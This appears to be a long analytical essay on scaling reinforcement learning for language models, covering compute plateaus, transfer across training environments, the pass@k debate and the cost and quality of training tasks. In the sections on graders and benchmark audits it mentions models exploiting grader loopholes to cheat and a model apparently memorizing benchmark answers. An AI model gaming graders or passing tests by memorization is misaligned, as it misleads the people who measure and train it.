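A test score can't rise in a straight line forever. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the curve bends. Their experiments, which produced the recipe in Epoch AI's comparison, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They described each run with the formula

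R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

Here R(C) is the pass rate after compute *C*, measured on problems held back from training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

If *B* is 1, for example, the model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid. Increasing compute tenfold from there adds 41 percentage points, and another tenfold increase adds only 8, bringing the total to 99%.

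The formula predicted long runs well. In the largest, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second. Developers can therefore stop weak methods early and check whether a promising one raises the ceiling or only reaches it sooner. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of tasks also raised it. Many other popular refinements mainly saved compute. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

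A lab without a more efficient method can get the same result by using more compute, but no amount of extra compute will take a model past its performance ceiling. Better environments could therefore be worth much more if they raise that ceiling than if they only save compute.

Khatri and colleagues didn't test this, because they kept the training data fixed at about 53,000 mathematics problems. More compute meant more passes through the same problems. Their plateau therefore shows what happens when a lab scales up RL without adding tasks, which is when one would most expect returns to shrink. Interconnects makes the same criticism and adds that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to solve most problems of this kind just by imitating worked solutions.

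Plateaus are also hard to predict from the early part of a run. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. When they fitted a straight line (on a logarithmic axis) and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. Over another 150 steps, which nearly doubled the compute, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model that also practiced coding leveled off.

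Adding a second kind of task didn't prevent a plateau in this pair of runs, but one pair is weak evidence. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics, which matters because labs mostly want new environments for subjects other than mathematics. If doubling compute can separate two curves that had looked the same, we can't infer much from a straight line in OpenAI's charts about the next thousandfold increase.

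Cheng and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether RL only makes models better at using methods they already had, which would explain a ceiling. Especially in mathematics, trained models usually solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. RL can apparently make very rare successes common enough to matter, so the original model's usual performance isn't a firm limit.

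The best public evidence against an early plateau is Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which reports that the model's success rate on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. This fits what Greenblatt expected of a model much more capable than those academics can usually train. But Meta was announcing a product and had reason to show its best curves. It also plotted results against steps rather than compute, and if each step used more compute than the last, the slope against compute would be shallower.

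Meta penalized long reasoning while training Muse Spark. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved further by lengthening its answers again. At least some of the gain from RL therefore doesn't require ever longer answers.

There may be no single formula that relates compute to performance in every environment. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in two video games and found that, in one of them, the best result for a given amount of compute didn't follow one straight line throughout training. The agents weren't language models, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a curve fitted to results on math problems will also describe office work.

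### Scaling the tasks along with the compute

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, filled part of the gap by varying the data. They trained open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and separately increased the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of rollouts on each task. As their measure of failure they used L = −log p, where *p* is the success rate on held-out tests, and they fitted

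L = K × D^(−α) + L∞.

*D* is the amount of one kind of data, *K* is a constant, and L∞ is the failure that remains however much of that data the model gets. A larger α means the removable part of the failure shrinks faster as *D* grows. The table gives α for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, and what it implies.

| What increases | α | Removable failure eliminated by doubling it | By a 32-fold increase |
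|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 76% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 59% |
| Rollouts per task | 0.11 | 7% | 32% |

The differences are striking because only the extra rollouts required much more training. When He and colleagues added environments or tasks, they kept the total number of rollouts constant, so the model practiced the same amount on more varied material. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject they tried, and they stress that it is more reliable than the exact values. Adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

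Experiments by He and colleagues give good support to the claim that labs can waste RL compute by training with too little variety. In one comparison, two runs with the same compute and number of tokens ended 14 percentage points apart because they divided their data differently. The researchers also worked out that, with ten times the compute, a developer should use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks and a model 1.8 times as large, but only 1.3 times as many rollouts per task.

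However, the recipe was at most 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the common practice of just adding rollouts. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, as Greenblatt estimated, that gain is worth only a little over two months of progress. Leading labs may gain more if their environments are especially poor, or less if they already divide their budgets sensibly. The experiments also used small models and software-generated environments, so they don't show how much expensive, carefully made environments would add.

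### Ord's forecast a year later

Overall progress has not slowed so far, though Ord expected it to as compute scaling contributed less. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to a very uncertain 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about six months later. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is also evidence against a slowdown.

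This counts against the expectation of an early slowdown, but it doesn't refute Ord's slopes. In the forum discussion, he said his main claim was the narrower one that adding compute would help less unless someone found a new way to scale. Better tasks, better algorithms and AI help with research could all have made up for a weaker boost from compute. Testing the slopes would require knowing how much RL compute the 2026 models used, which the labs haven't published.

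The million-fold increase is also easier to reach if better methods count towards it, because hardware would not have to grow a million-fold. If effective RL compute grew at Greenblatt's 16-fold a year, the increase would take about five years. Progress from RL would still be much slower than during the rapid scale-up of 2024 and 2025.

In later comments, Ord raises two further limits. The published curves for longer reasoning mostly stop before the model fills its context window, which is a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After that, the model has to continue from a summary of its work, and Ord guesses that extra reasoning will then help somewhat less. He also points out that RL improves only skills that a grader can check and that companies care enough about to train heavily. Benchmarks tend to test those same skills. A lab could therefore keep its benchmark scores on trend by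 adding compute where it has good environments, while its models improved much less at everything else.

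## Whether training on more kinds of environment carries over to new tasks

Ord's last concern is that RL improves only the skills labs choose to train. This challenges the GPT-3 comparison, which assumes that practice in enough varied environments prepares a model for kinds of task it has never practiced. Researchers call this effect transfer, or generalization, and several groups have measured it in small models since late 2025.

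### How researchers test for transfer

A controlled test trains copies of the same model on different numbers of environments, say 4 for one copy and 256 for another, and then tests them on environments that neither trained on. Both copies must make the same number of rollouts in training. Otherwise the second copy gets more practice as well as more variety, and the test can't separate their effects.

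Results also depend on how much the test differs from the training tasks. Fixing a new bug in a familiar repository requires less transfer than working in an unfamiliar one, and moving from repositories to contracts requires much more. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* warns that scores on tasks close to the training set are easy to raise and may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Its example is Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks. Models trained on these tasks improved a lot on similar ones, but hardly at all on a separate human-written test unless they had first learned from worked examples.

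Deciding what counts as a different environment is harder than it sounds. A program that asks a model to sort lists can produce endless lists of any length, but they all follow the same rules. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment by its rules, meaning the actions it allows, their effects, what the model can see and what feedback it gets. They measure the distance between environments E and E′ as

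d(E, E′) = max over π of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′)).

Here π is a way of acting, and z is the resulting record of observations, actions and feedback. P gives the probability of each possible record, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If d is zero, no way of acting can reveal a difference between the two environments, so they are the same to the model even if their code is completely different. By this definition, a repository with a thousand bugs is one environment with a thousand tasks.

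### More environments, same budget

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments. The model gets a specific input, such as a list of numbers, and has to work out the correct output by reasoning, not by writing a program. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, and software adjusts their difficulty to keep the model near a target pass rate. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 8, 64, 512 or all 2,739 environments, with the same training budget each time. They then tested the models on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

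Both models did better with more environments. Judging by the published chart, going from 8 to 2,739 raised the smaller model's average by roughly six percentage points and the larger model's by roughly two. Training ran for about 1,200 steps of 64 problems each, so a model with 8 environments practiced about 9,600 problems from each, while a model with all 2,739 practiced about 28 from each. The model with 8 kept advancing to harder problems but ended up with a lower benchmark score. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that difficulty can't replace variety, because a harder problem, such as one with a longer list, still involves the same patterns and mistakes.

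But most of the improvement came from RL itself, and the variety of environments added only about 2 points. Training on an ordinary set of 7,500 mathematics problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 35.9% to 52.0%, and training on all 2,739 environments raised it to 54.3%.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, ran a similar test with 400 hand-built environments, including sorting, Sudoku and calculus. They set 50 aside for testing and trained each of four models, with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. All four did better on the 50 unseen environments when they had trained on more environments. Each environment could supply unlimited problems, so the models trained on fewer hadn't simply run out of data. However, the same team designed all 400, and all are exercises with short, checkable answers, so the result is better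 evidence of transfer between related puzzles than to office work.

Tool use is closer to what labs want to sell. In tool-use experiments, a model completes requests by calling functions that search for information or change records, as a customer-service agent might when rebooking a flight. *Agent World Model* (2026), the separate project *Agent-World* (2026), *ToolVerse* (2026) and *EnvFactory* (2026) each varied the number of software-generated training environments and tested the trained models on outside benchmarks.

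| Study | Training environments | Result on outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent World Model* | 10, 100 and 526 | Severe decline with 10, substantial gain with 100, further gain with 526 |
| *Agent-World* | 0 to 1,978 | Average on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 |
| *ToolVerse* | 100 to 422 | Score on one benchmark rose from 35.0% to 37.5% |
| *EnvFactory* | 50, 75 and 85 | Gains at both steps, smaller at the second |

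*Agent-World* has the most impressive curve, but it probably overstates the effect of RL. The score with zero environments matches that of the original Qwen3-8B. Before RL, the team trained its models to imitate 40,000 worked rollouts, so part of the rise seems to come from imitating a stronger model. Half of the total gain also came from one web-search test, on which the score rose from 7% to 47%.

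The evidence that returns flatten is uneven too. *EnvFactory* reports diminishing returns, but its first step added 25 environments and its second only 10, so the second gain would probably be smaller anyway. The flattening in *Agent-World* is more convincing because the last part of its curve covers a nearly fourfold increase in environments. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, saw no sign that improvement had stopped at 2,739 environments. The two studies' counts aren't directly comparable, since one counts puzzle templates and the other counts databases with their own sets of tools.

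The most interesting result for the jump view is in *Agent World Model*, where training was harmful with 10 environments but clearly helpful with 100. The model had probably overfitted to the first 10. This is the closest any of these experiments came to showing a threshold, but leading labs passed that scale long ago. DeepSeek alone had generated 1,827 environments for general work by December 2025. None of the curves shows a second threshold beyond which models suddenly do well at everything, but the experiments couldn't have found one that requires 100,000 environments or a much larger model.

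### What has to vary

He and colleagues found that adding environments reduced failures faster than adding tasks or rollouts. To study what makes a new environment useful, they also distinguished three kinds of change and fitted an exponent for each.

| What changes | Example | Exponent | Removable failure eliminated by doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting itself | A different repository, app or website | 0.44 | 26% |
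| The rules within a setting | Test results in a different format | 0.28 | 18% |
| Only the content | Another bug in the same repository | 0.07 | 5% |

One comparison used 64 coding environments and the same amount of training in each case. Models trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of tasks in unfamiliar repositories, while those trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. Many of the environments that vendors count as new may therefore be much less useful than their number suggests.

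New settings are the most useful kind of variety, but also the most expensive. He and colleagues estimate that they are the best use of money only while each costs less than about $40, including the cost of running it, and a repository with working tests probably costs more. That limit is based on their own small training runs. A lab that spends thousands of dollars on compute for a single task can justify paying far more for a new setting.

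Variety also seems to help mainly with whatever varied in training. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained a robot to handle one object in up to 16 scenes. Success in unfamiliar scenes rose by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. With unfamiliar objects, the robot did worse than before training, and its performance recovered with more scenes under only one of the two methods. Training with more objects worked better for new objects. Robot control differs greatly from office work, but if a similar pattern held there, adding a hundred spreadsheet environments would do little to improve a model's work on contracts.

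Choosing environments well can matter as much as having more of them. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) compared a random set of environments with an equally large set chosen to cover more varied abilities. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the more varied set raised success from 13.4% to 18.3% on one group of unfamiliar tasks and from 8.4% to 11.8% on another. A lab that has bought environments haphazardly might get a similar gain without buying any more.

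Training in a single environment carried over only slightly to others in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used five environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The smaller models improved by an average of 51 percentage points in the environment they had trained in, but by only 3.3 in the other four. For the larger models, the gains were 41 and 3.4 points.

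Individual results varied widely around the averages, and training in one environment can make a model worse in another. Training on the search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the online shop from 29% to 47%, because the model learned to write better queries and pick out the relevant details. Training on the grid world instead lowered the score from 29% to 10%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on that list and struggled without it.

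This looks a lot like models learning one skill at a time. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on the five environments in turn, it kept most of what it had learned earlier and did about as well as a model trained on all five at once. That is useful to a lab, because new skills don't have to displace old ones, but a model could achieve it with little transfer between environments.

Another possibility is that models can't handle completely new programs but can combine familiar ones in new ways. In *CrossEnv* (2026), models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters got better at tasks that combined environments they had never used together in training. The training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls, but the two larger models also improved on tasks that needed 24 to 28. The smallest model got worse on the longer tasks late in training. If much office work consists of new combinations of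 a few dozen programs, this kind of transfer could be very useful, and labs wouldn't need a separate environment for every combination.

### From small models to the frontier

The language models in these experiments were far smaller and weaker than the leading labs' models, with at most 14 billion parameters where the studies give a size. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Larger models have learned more from pretraining and might generalize better from the same environments. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the exponent for environments rose from 0.38 for a model with 4 billion parameters to 0.43 for one with 14 billion, but the error ranges overlap. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, however, variety helped the smaller model more.

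A bigger problem is that small models have more basics to learn. On MCP-Mark, which tests work with programs such as GitHub and Notion, the 8-billion-parameter *Agent-World* model scored 8.9% after all its training, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%. A small model's first few hundred environments may mostly teach it to call tools correctly and read the results. Frontier models already do this well, so they have probably passed the steep early part of these curves. The finding that new settings help more than extra attempts at old tasks seems more likely to hold for frontier models, although He and colleagues leave that test to future work.

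The best public hint from a larger model comes from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a 2026 family whose first model has 397 billion parameters. According to The Decoder, the developers credit much of the improvement over Qwen3 to a greatly expanded RL stage, in which they made the environments more varied and difficult instead of tuning the model for individual benchmarks. But Qwen3.5 also has a new architecture and more training data, so comparing it with Qwen3 can't isolate the effect of environments. Qwen's model card mentions RL across "million-agent environments", which may refer to the number of agents running at once rather than a million different environments.

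### New abilities or better reliability

Some researchers doubt that RL teaches models anything new, even on the tasks they practice. On this view, it only makes a model more likely to use methods it had already picked up in pretraining. The debate turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

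pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them on 10% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts per problem, the base model has about a 99.5% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), while the trained model still solves only the first, for an average of 50%. The trained model is much more useful when it has only one attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

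*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when each had one or a few attempts, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that the RL methods of the time mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

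Lucky guesses make results with very large *k* hard to interpret. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would get the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the base models' attempts, so guessing doesn't explain the whole effect.

The main reply is that RL needs to run longer and on more varied problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed at regardless of the number of attempts. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. In areas where it was already strong, such as mathematics, extra training sometimes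 brought little or no benefit when the model was allowed many attempts. Cheng and colleagues' mixed results, with losses in mathematics and gains on a planning puzzle, fit this pattern well.

Both sides may therefore be right, but about different tasks. Most of the early evidence came from mathematics and coding, and base models' pretraining data included a great deal of both. An unfamiliar office program is more like the planning puzzle, because the model has more left to learn.

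More varied training may also keep a model from settling on too few methods. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training Llama-3.1-8B on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 generated problems spread across four kinds of environment. The varied set was smaller but gave higher pass@10 scores on coding and better results on mathematics, which neither set targeted.

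Zeng and colleagues tested whether new environments could help a model that had stopped improving, a later version of the *ProRL* model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the old problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points. This is some of the best evidence that labs can mistake a shortage of good environments for a limit of RL, though the gain is modest and came from a very small model.

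In practice, the distinction between reliability and ability is less sharp than the debate suggests. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61%. RL could therefore enable a model to finish long tasks that it almost never finished before, without teaching it any new steps. The time horizon could grow rapidly even if RL mainly improves reliability.

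Transfer matters more for tasks that need a method the model doesn't have, since the model learns nothing from RL when every rollout fails. Varied environments could help by providing easier tasks that teach part of the method, but only if what the model learns on those tasks carries over to the harder ones.

### Building in skills one by one

Dwarkesh Patel made the skeptical case in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025). He pointed out that an industry was building environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to practice with every program they might use before they start a job. Patel thought this effort was hard to reconcile with a belief in short timelines. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in teaching them all these skills beforehand, and if they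 won't, AI that can do everything a person can is not close.

One of Patel's examples is a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for every small part of their job.

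This is a strong argument against expecting environments to automate whole occupations quickly, but it is less persuasive for common software. An AI lab has to teach a model to use Excel only once, and every copy then has the skill, so the cost per user can be tiny even if nothing transfers. The biologist's slides are different, because few other people have exactly the same task, and the laboratory may change its methods next year.

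Andrew Ho, another skeptic, argued in July 2026 that RL generalizes poorly, and estimated that the data it would therefore need would cost $100 billion. That would buy 50 million tasks at $2,000 each. It is about 100 times the yearly environment budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed, and roughly what OpenAI planned to spend on training models in 2026 and 2027 combined. The industry could raise that much over several years if the results were good enough. But under Ho's assumptions, models would accumulate skills over a long period, so progress would look like a steady trend rather than a sharp acceleration, even if the total effect were enormous.

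Some evidence points to broader gains than Patel's and Ho's arguments would suggest. Training on Zeng and colleagues' puzzles, which were designed as teaching exercises rather than imitations of real work, improved performance on independent tests of mathematics, coding and logic. The 8-billion-parameter *Agent-World* model did better than the original model on tests that its training hadn't targeted. Its score on Claw-Eval, a benchmark for AI assistants, rose from 25.6% to 30.5%. Meta also reported that Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks outside its training set. None of these results shows a model learning a new job by itself, but they are evidence against the idea that each environment teaches only its own skill.

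The amount of transfer still matters. In the two cases, Xi and colleagues' models gained about 15 and 12 times as much on their training environment as elsewhere. With ratios this large, a lab that wants a particular skill will usually do better to train for it directly. This may partly explain the gap Greenblatt sees between easily verified tasks and other work.

Patel became much more optimistic about the pace of AI progress in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Since computers can check proofs, that progress is only weak evidence that skills transfer to work that is hard to grade. It is better evidence that AI could take over much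 of AI research, where Patel thinks good measures of success already exist. AI systems doing that research might then work out how to make models learn on the job, so labs would no longer have to build in each skill beforehand.

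## How fast good environments can be made

Until models can learn a new job by themselves, labs have to build environments for them to practice in. A sudden jump in capability would therefore require a sudden increase in the supply of good environments. How fast that supply can grow depends on how much skilled work each environment takes and how much of that work models can take over.

### What makes a task usable

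A grader can err by rewarding an attempt that failed, which teaches the model to cheat, or by rejecting one that succeeded. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried mostly about cheating. One founder said that closing a grader's loopholes takes many rounds of checking and was still a top priority, even though models had become less likely to exploit them over the previous year.

Tests that reject correct solutions are harmful too. Suppose a model solves a task correctly 8% of the time, but the tests accept only a quarter of its correct solutions. The measured pass rate drops to 2%, and the chance that a group of eight rollouts gives no learning signal rises from 51% to 85%. When there is a signal, it partly rewards whatever made the accepted solutions pass, which may just be a function name that happens to match the one the tests use.

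Practitioners want a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, which also helps to rule out impossible tasks. For tasks with a 0% pass rate, one founder's solution was a blind solve, in which another person attempts the task without help. If a task takes a day, a blind solve adds at least a day of skilled work.

The tasks also have to work as a collection. One researcher wanted a smooth range of difficulty, and another person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. A researcher also said that tasks should resemble each other and draw on common skills. A collection can do this and still include the unfamiliar settings that He and colleagues found teach the most, if the settings change while skills such as reading error messages recur. That takes planning, which is harder than sending a hundred contractors a list of separate tasks.

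Office work adds further difficulties. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that sell training data, describes a boss who asks a model to arrange a meeting with someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to search chats, emails and a calendar to find out who and when. The supplier therefore needs a working imitation of each program, and has to undo every sent message and changed record before the next rollout. Many suppliers still deliver recordings of a person completing the task step by step, so the environment may have no response if the model tries a different route.

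Grading such a task is laborious because the grader has to check details such as whether an email went to the right person with its attachment. Experts break the requirements into separate criteria, sometimes 40 or 50 and occasionally more than 100. If each of 50 criteria independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are is about 61%. One bad criterion can ruin a task that requires a perfect score, though it may not matter much when the model gets partial credit.

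### Faults that survive careful checking

Labs don't publish error rates for their training tasks, but OpenAI has audited two public benchmarks built in much the same way. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 existing tasks and removing those with problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, covering the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%).

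In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task was to make a diagramming tool recognize Python's type hints, and its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. A model that chose another name would fail, however good its code was. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One set of tests came from a code change that fixed three problems, but the description covered only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

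The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI selected because o3 struggled with them, not the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. But the higher figure may be more relevant to training, because the tasks still worth training on are those a model sometimes fails. As a model masters the sound tasks, broken ones make up a growing share of the rest.

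OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which draws longer tasks automatically from the history of code repositories. It withdrew the recommendation after an audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision and confirmed 200, while a separate team of engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

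The best models had nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must be passing at least a third of those. Some tests are too weak to detect an incomplete fix. Models may also have memorized the answers, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning used information about a later version of the software. Training on such tasks would reward incomplete work or memorization.

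Training can tolerate some faults that would spoil a benchmark, since a task that no attempt can pass wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. Vendors may also check their best tasks more thoroughly than OpenAI's experts did in 2024. Still, at least one in six of the tasks those experts checked had a serious fault even after three expert reviews each.

### Quality control and skilled people

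A founder told Barber and Denain that the number one bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up. This founder found it fairly easy to find experts but hard to manage them and check their work. A researcher at a newer lab said contractors need motivation as well as pay, and that someone has to make sure they aren't just getting a language model to write the tasks. Another founder could have earned more but couldn't make tasks of the required quality any faster.

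Finding the experts may have become harder since then. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at the data company Mercor, told Huxiu that finding an engineer who writes good Python is no longer enough, and that Mercor also needs to see how that person gets different tools to work together inside a customer-management system. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best task writers were people who had long experience with frontier models or had created benchmarks that others use. Labs can hire more programmers quickly, but the supply of such people is limited.

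Buyers are getting stricter. Huxiu reports that model companies now calculate the return on the data they buy, run experiments to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. There are also unconfirmed reports of experts putting their names on model-generated data. Stricter buying should raise quality over time, but it also slows expansion, because a lab may need a training experiment to tell whether a batch is good.

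Mercor estimates that leading labs have obtained only 2–5% of the data they need, though it sells that data and so is not a neutral source. If the estimate is right, labs need 20 to 50 times as much data as they have, which suggests that the supply will grow over years rather than arrive suddenly.

### A budget for ten thousand years of practice

Mechanize's founders estimated that a GPT-3 moment for RL would take about 10,000 years of practice, counted around the clock. That comes to

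10,000 × 8,766 hours ≈ 88 million hours,

or about 11 million tasks that would each take a person eight hours. At the usual $200 to $2,000 a task, they would cost between $2.2 billion and $22 billion. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year would buy somewhere between 5% and 45% of them.

The lower end, $200 a task, isn't realistic for tasks this long. In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts $100 as about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At that rate, $200 pays for two hours, which isn't enough for one person to attempt the task. Mechanize says a task usually takes one of its engineers about a week to build, or roughly $4,000 at the same rate. Eleven million such tasks would cost $44 billion and take 220,000 engineers a year.

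Checking tasks is also expensive. OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro. If five people spent an hour on each of the 11 million tasks, that would add $5.5 billion. If the reviewers rejected 30% of the tasks, the lab would have to commission nearly 16 million to end up with 11 million.

Greenblatt's examples make the supply look more manageable. With $1 billion, a company could buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. Greenblatt expects engineers to build many similar environments at once, which spreads the cost of careful work across the batch. This is probably how labs would get to millions. But He and colleagues found that their models learned far less from another bug in a familiar repository than from a new repository, so tasks made in large batches may provide much less useful practice than the same number of more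 varied tasks.

Spending more money also can't eliminate all the delay from training on long tasks. An environment for a task that takes a person a month would usually run for less than a month, because METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If a model is five times faster, a month of full-time work (167 hours) takes it about 33 hours. A training run with 100 steps, each waiting for the previous one, would then take about four and a half months. Labs can shorten this by starting new rollouts before old ones finish, but they would still get feedback much more slowly than on short tasks.

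### When cheap tasks waste compute

The right price for a task depends on how much compute a lab spends training on it, and the published estimates are far apart.

| Estimate | Rollouts per task | Cost per rollout | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 100 to 1,000 | $0.10 to $1 | $10 to $1,000 |
| Erdil and colleagues, August 2025 | 320 (five rounds of 64) | $1.50 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, a year later | 320 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
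| A reader's estimate, at Greenblatt's prices | About 10,000 | $0.10 to $1 | $1,000 to $10,000 |

Erdil and colleagues expected the cost to rise because rollouts were getting longer. A typical attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task took about 20,000 tokens, while in their experience the tasks used to train frontier models took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that such lengths were growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the training tasks would take 500,000 tokens by August 2026.

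Their estimate is probably too high for a typical task, because it is based on customer prices and many training tasks are much shorter. The reader of Redwood Research's essay assumed 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or about 10,000 rollouts in total. A training step normally mixes rollouts from many tasks, so this total fits an environment with many tasks better than a single task.

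These differences matter because a bad task uses up compute just like a good one. Suppose a lab can buy tasks for $100, of which half are sound, or for $1,000, of which nine in ten are. The full cost of each sound task, including the compute wasted on broken ones, is

(price + compute per task) ÷ share of sound tasks.

| Compute per task | Cost per sound task when buying at $100 | Cost per sound task when buying at $1,000 |
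|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 | $1,222 |
| $1,025 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,778 |

In this example, cheap tasks are the better buy until compute reaches about $1,000 per task. A lab should therefore buy cheap tasks over most of Greenblatt's range, but pay for quality at $2,400. The shares of sound tasks are invented, but the example shows why people can agree that bad tasks waste compute and still disagree about how much to pay for good ones.

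The example leaves out two opposing factors. A lab can drop a task after one group of failed rollouts, which costs $480 instead of $2,400 in the more expensive scenario. But this doesn't catch tasks that the model passes by cheating, because they look like successes. Such tasks can make the model worse, which is a good reason to pay more for a reliable grader than the calculation alone would justify.

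Erdil and colleagues, who sell expensive tasks, predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task for their main models within about a year. In early 2026, people in the industry still put the usual price at $2,000 or less. Greenblatt expects companies to spend roughly a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because an established industry can supply them with more chips, but they can't expand the supply of good environments nearly as fast. If so, labs may keep training on tasks they know are too cheap because they can't get enough better ones.

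### Tasks made by machines

The supply could grow much faster if models built the environments. Pipelines already use models this way for simple coding tasks. SWE-rebench and DeepSeek each used fewer than one in twenty of their candidates. These low yields aren't a serious problem, because rejected candidates waste little besides computing time and the internet has plenty of code.

The faults that get through are more of a problem. SWE-rebench checks that a task's tests accept the human programmer's fix, but the tests might still reject every other correct solution, and the description might omit something the tests require. The task with the unmentioned function name would pass this check. If SWE-rebench had the same share of broken tasks as SWE-Bench Pro, which also comes from repository histories, about 15,000 of its 21,336 tasks would be sound.

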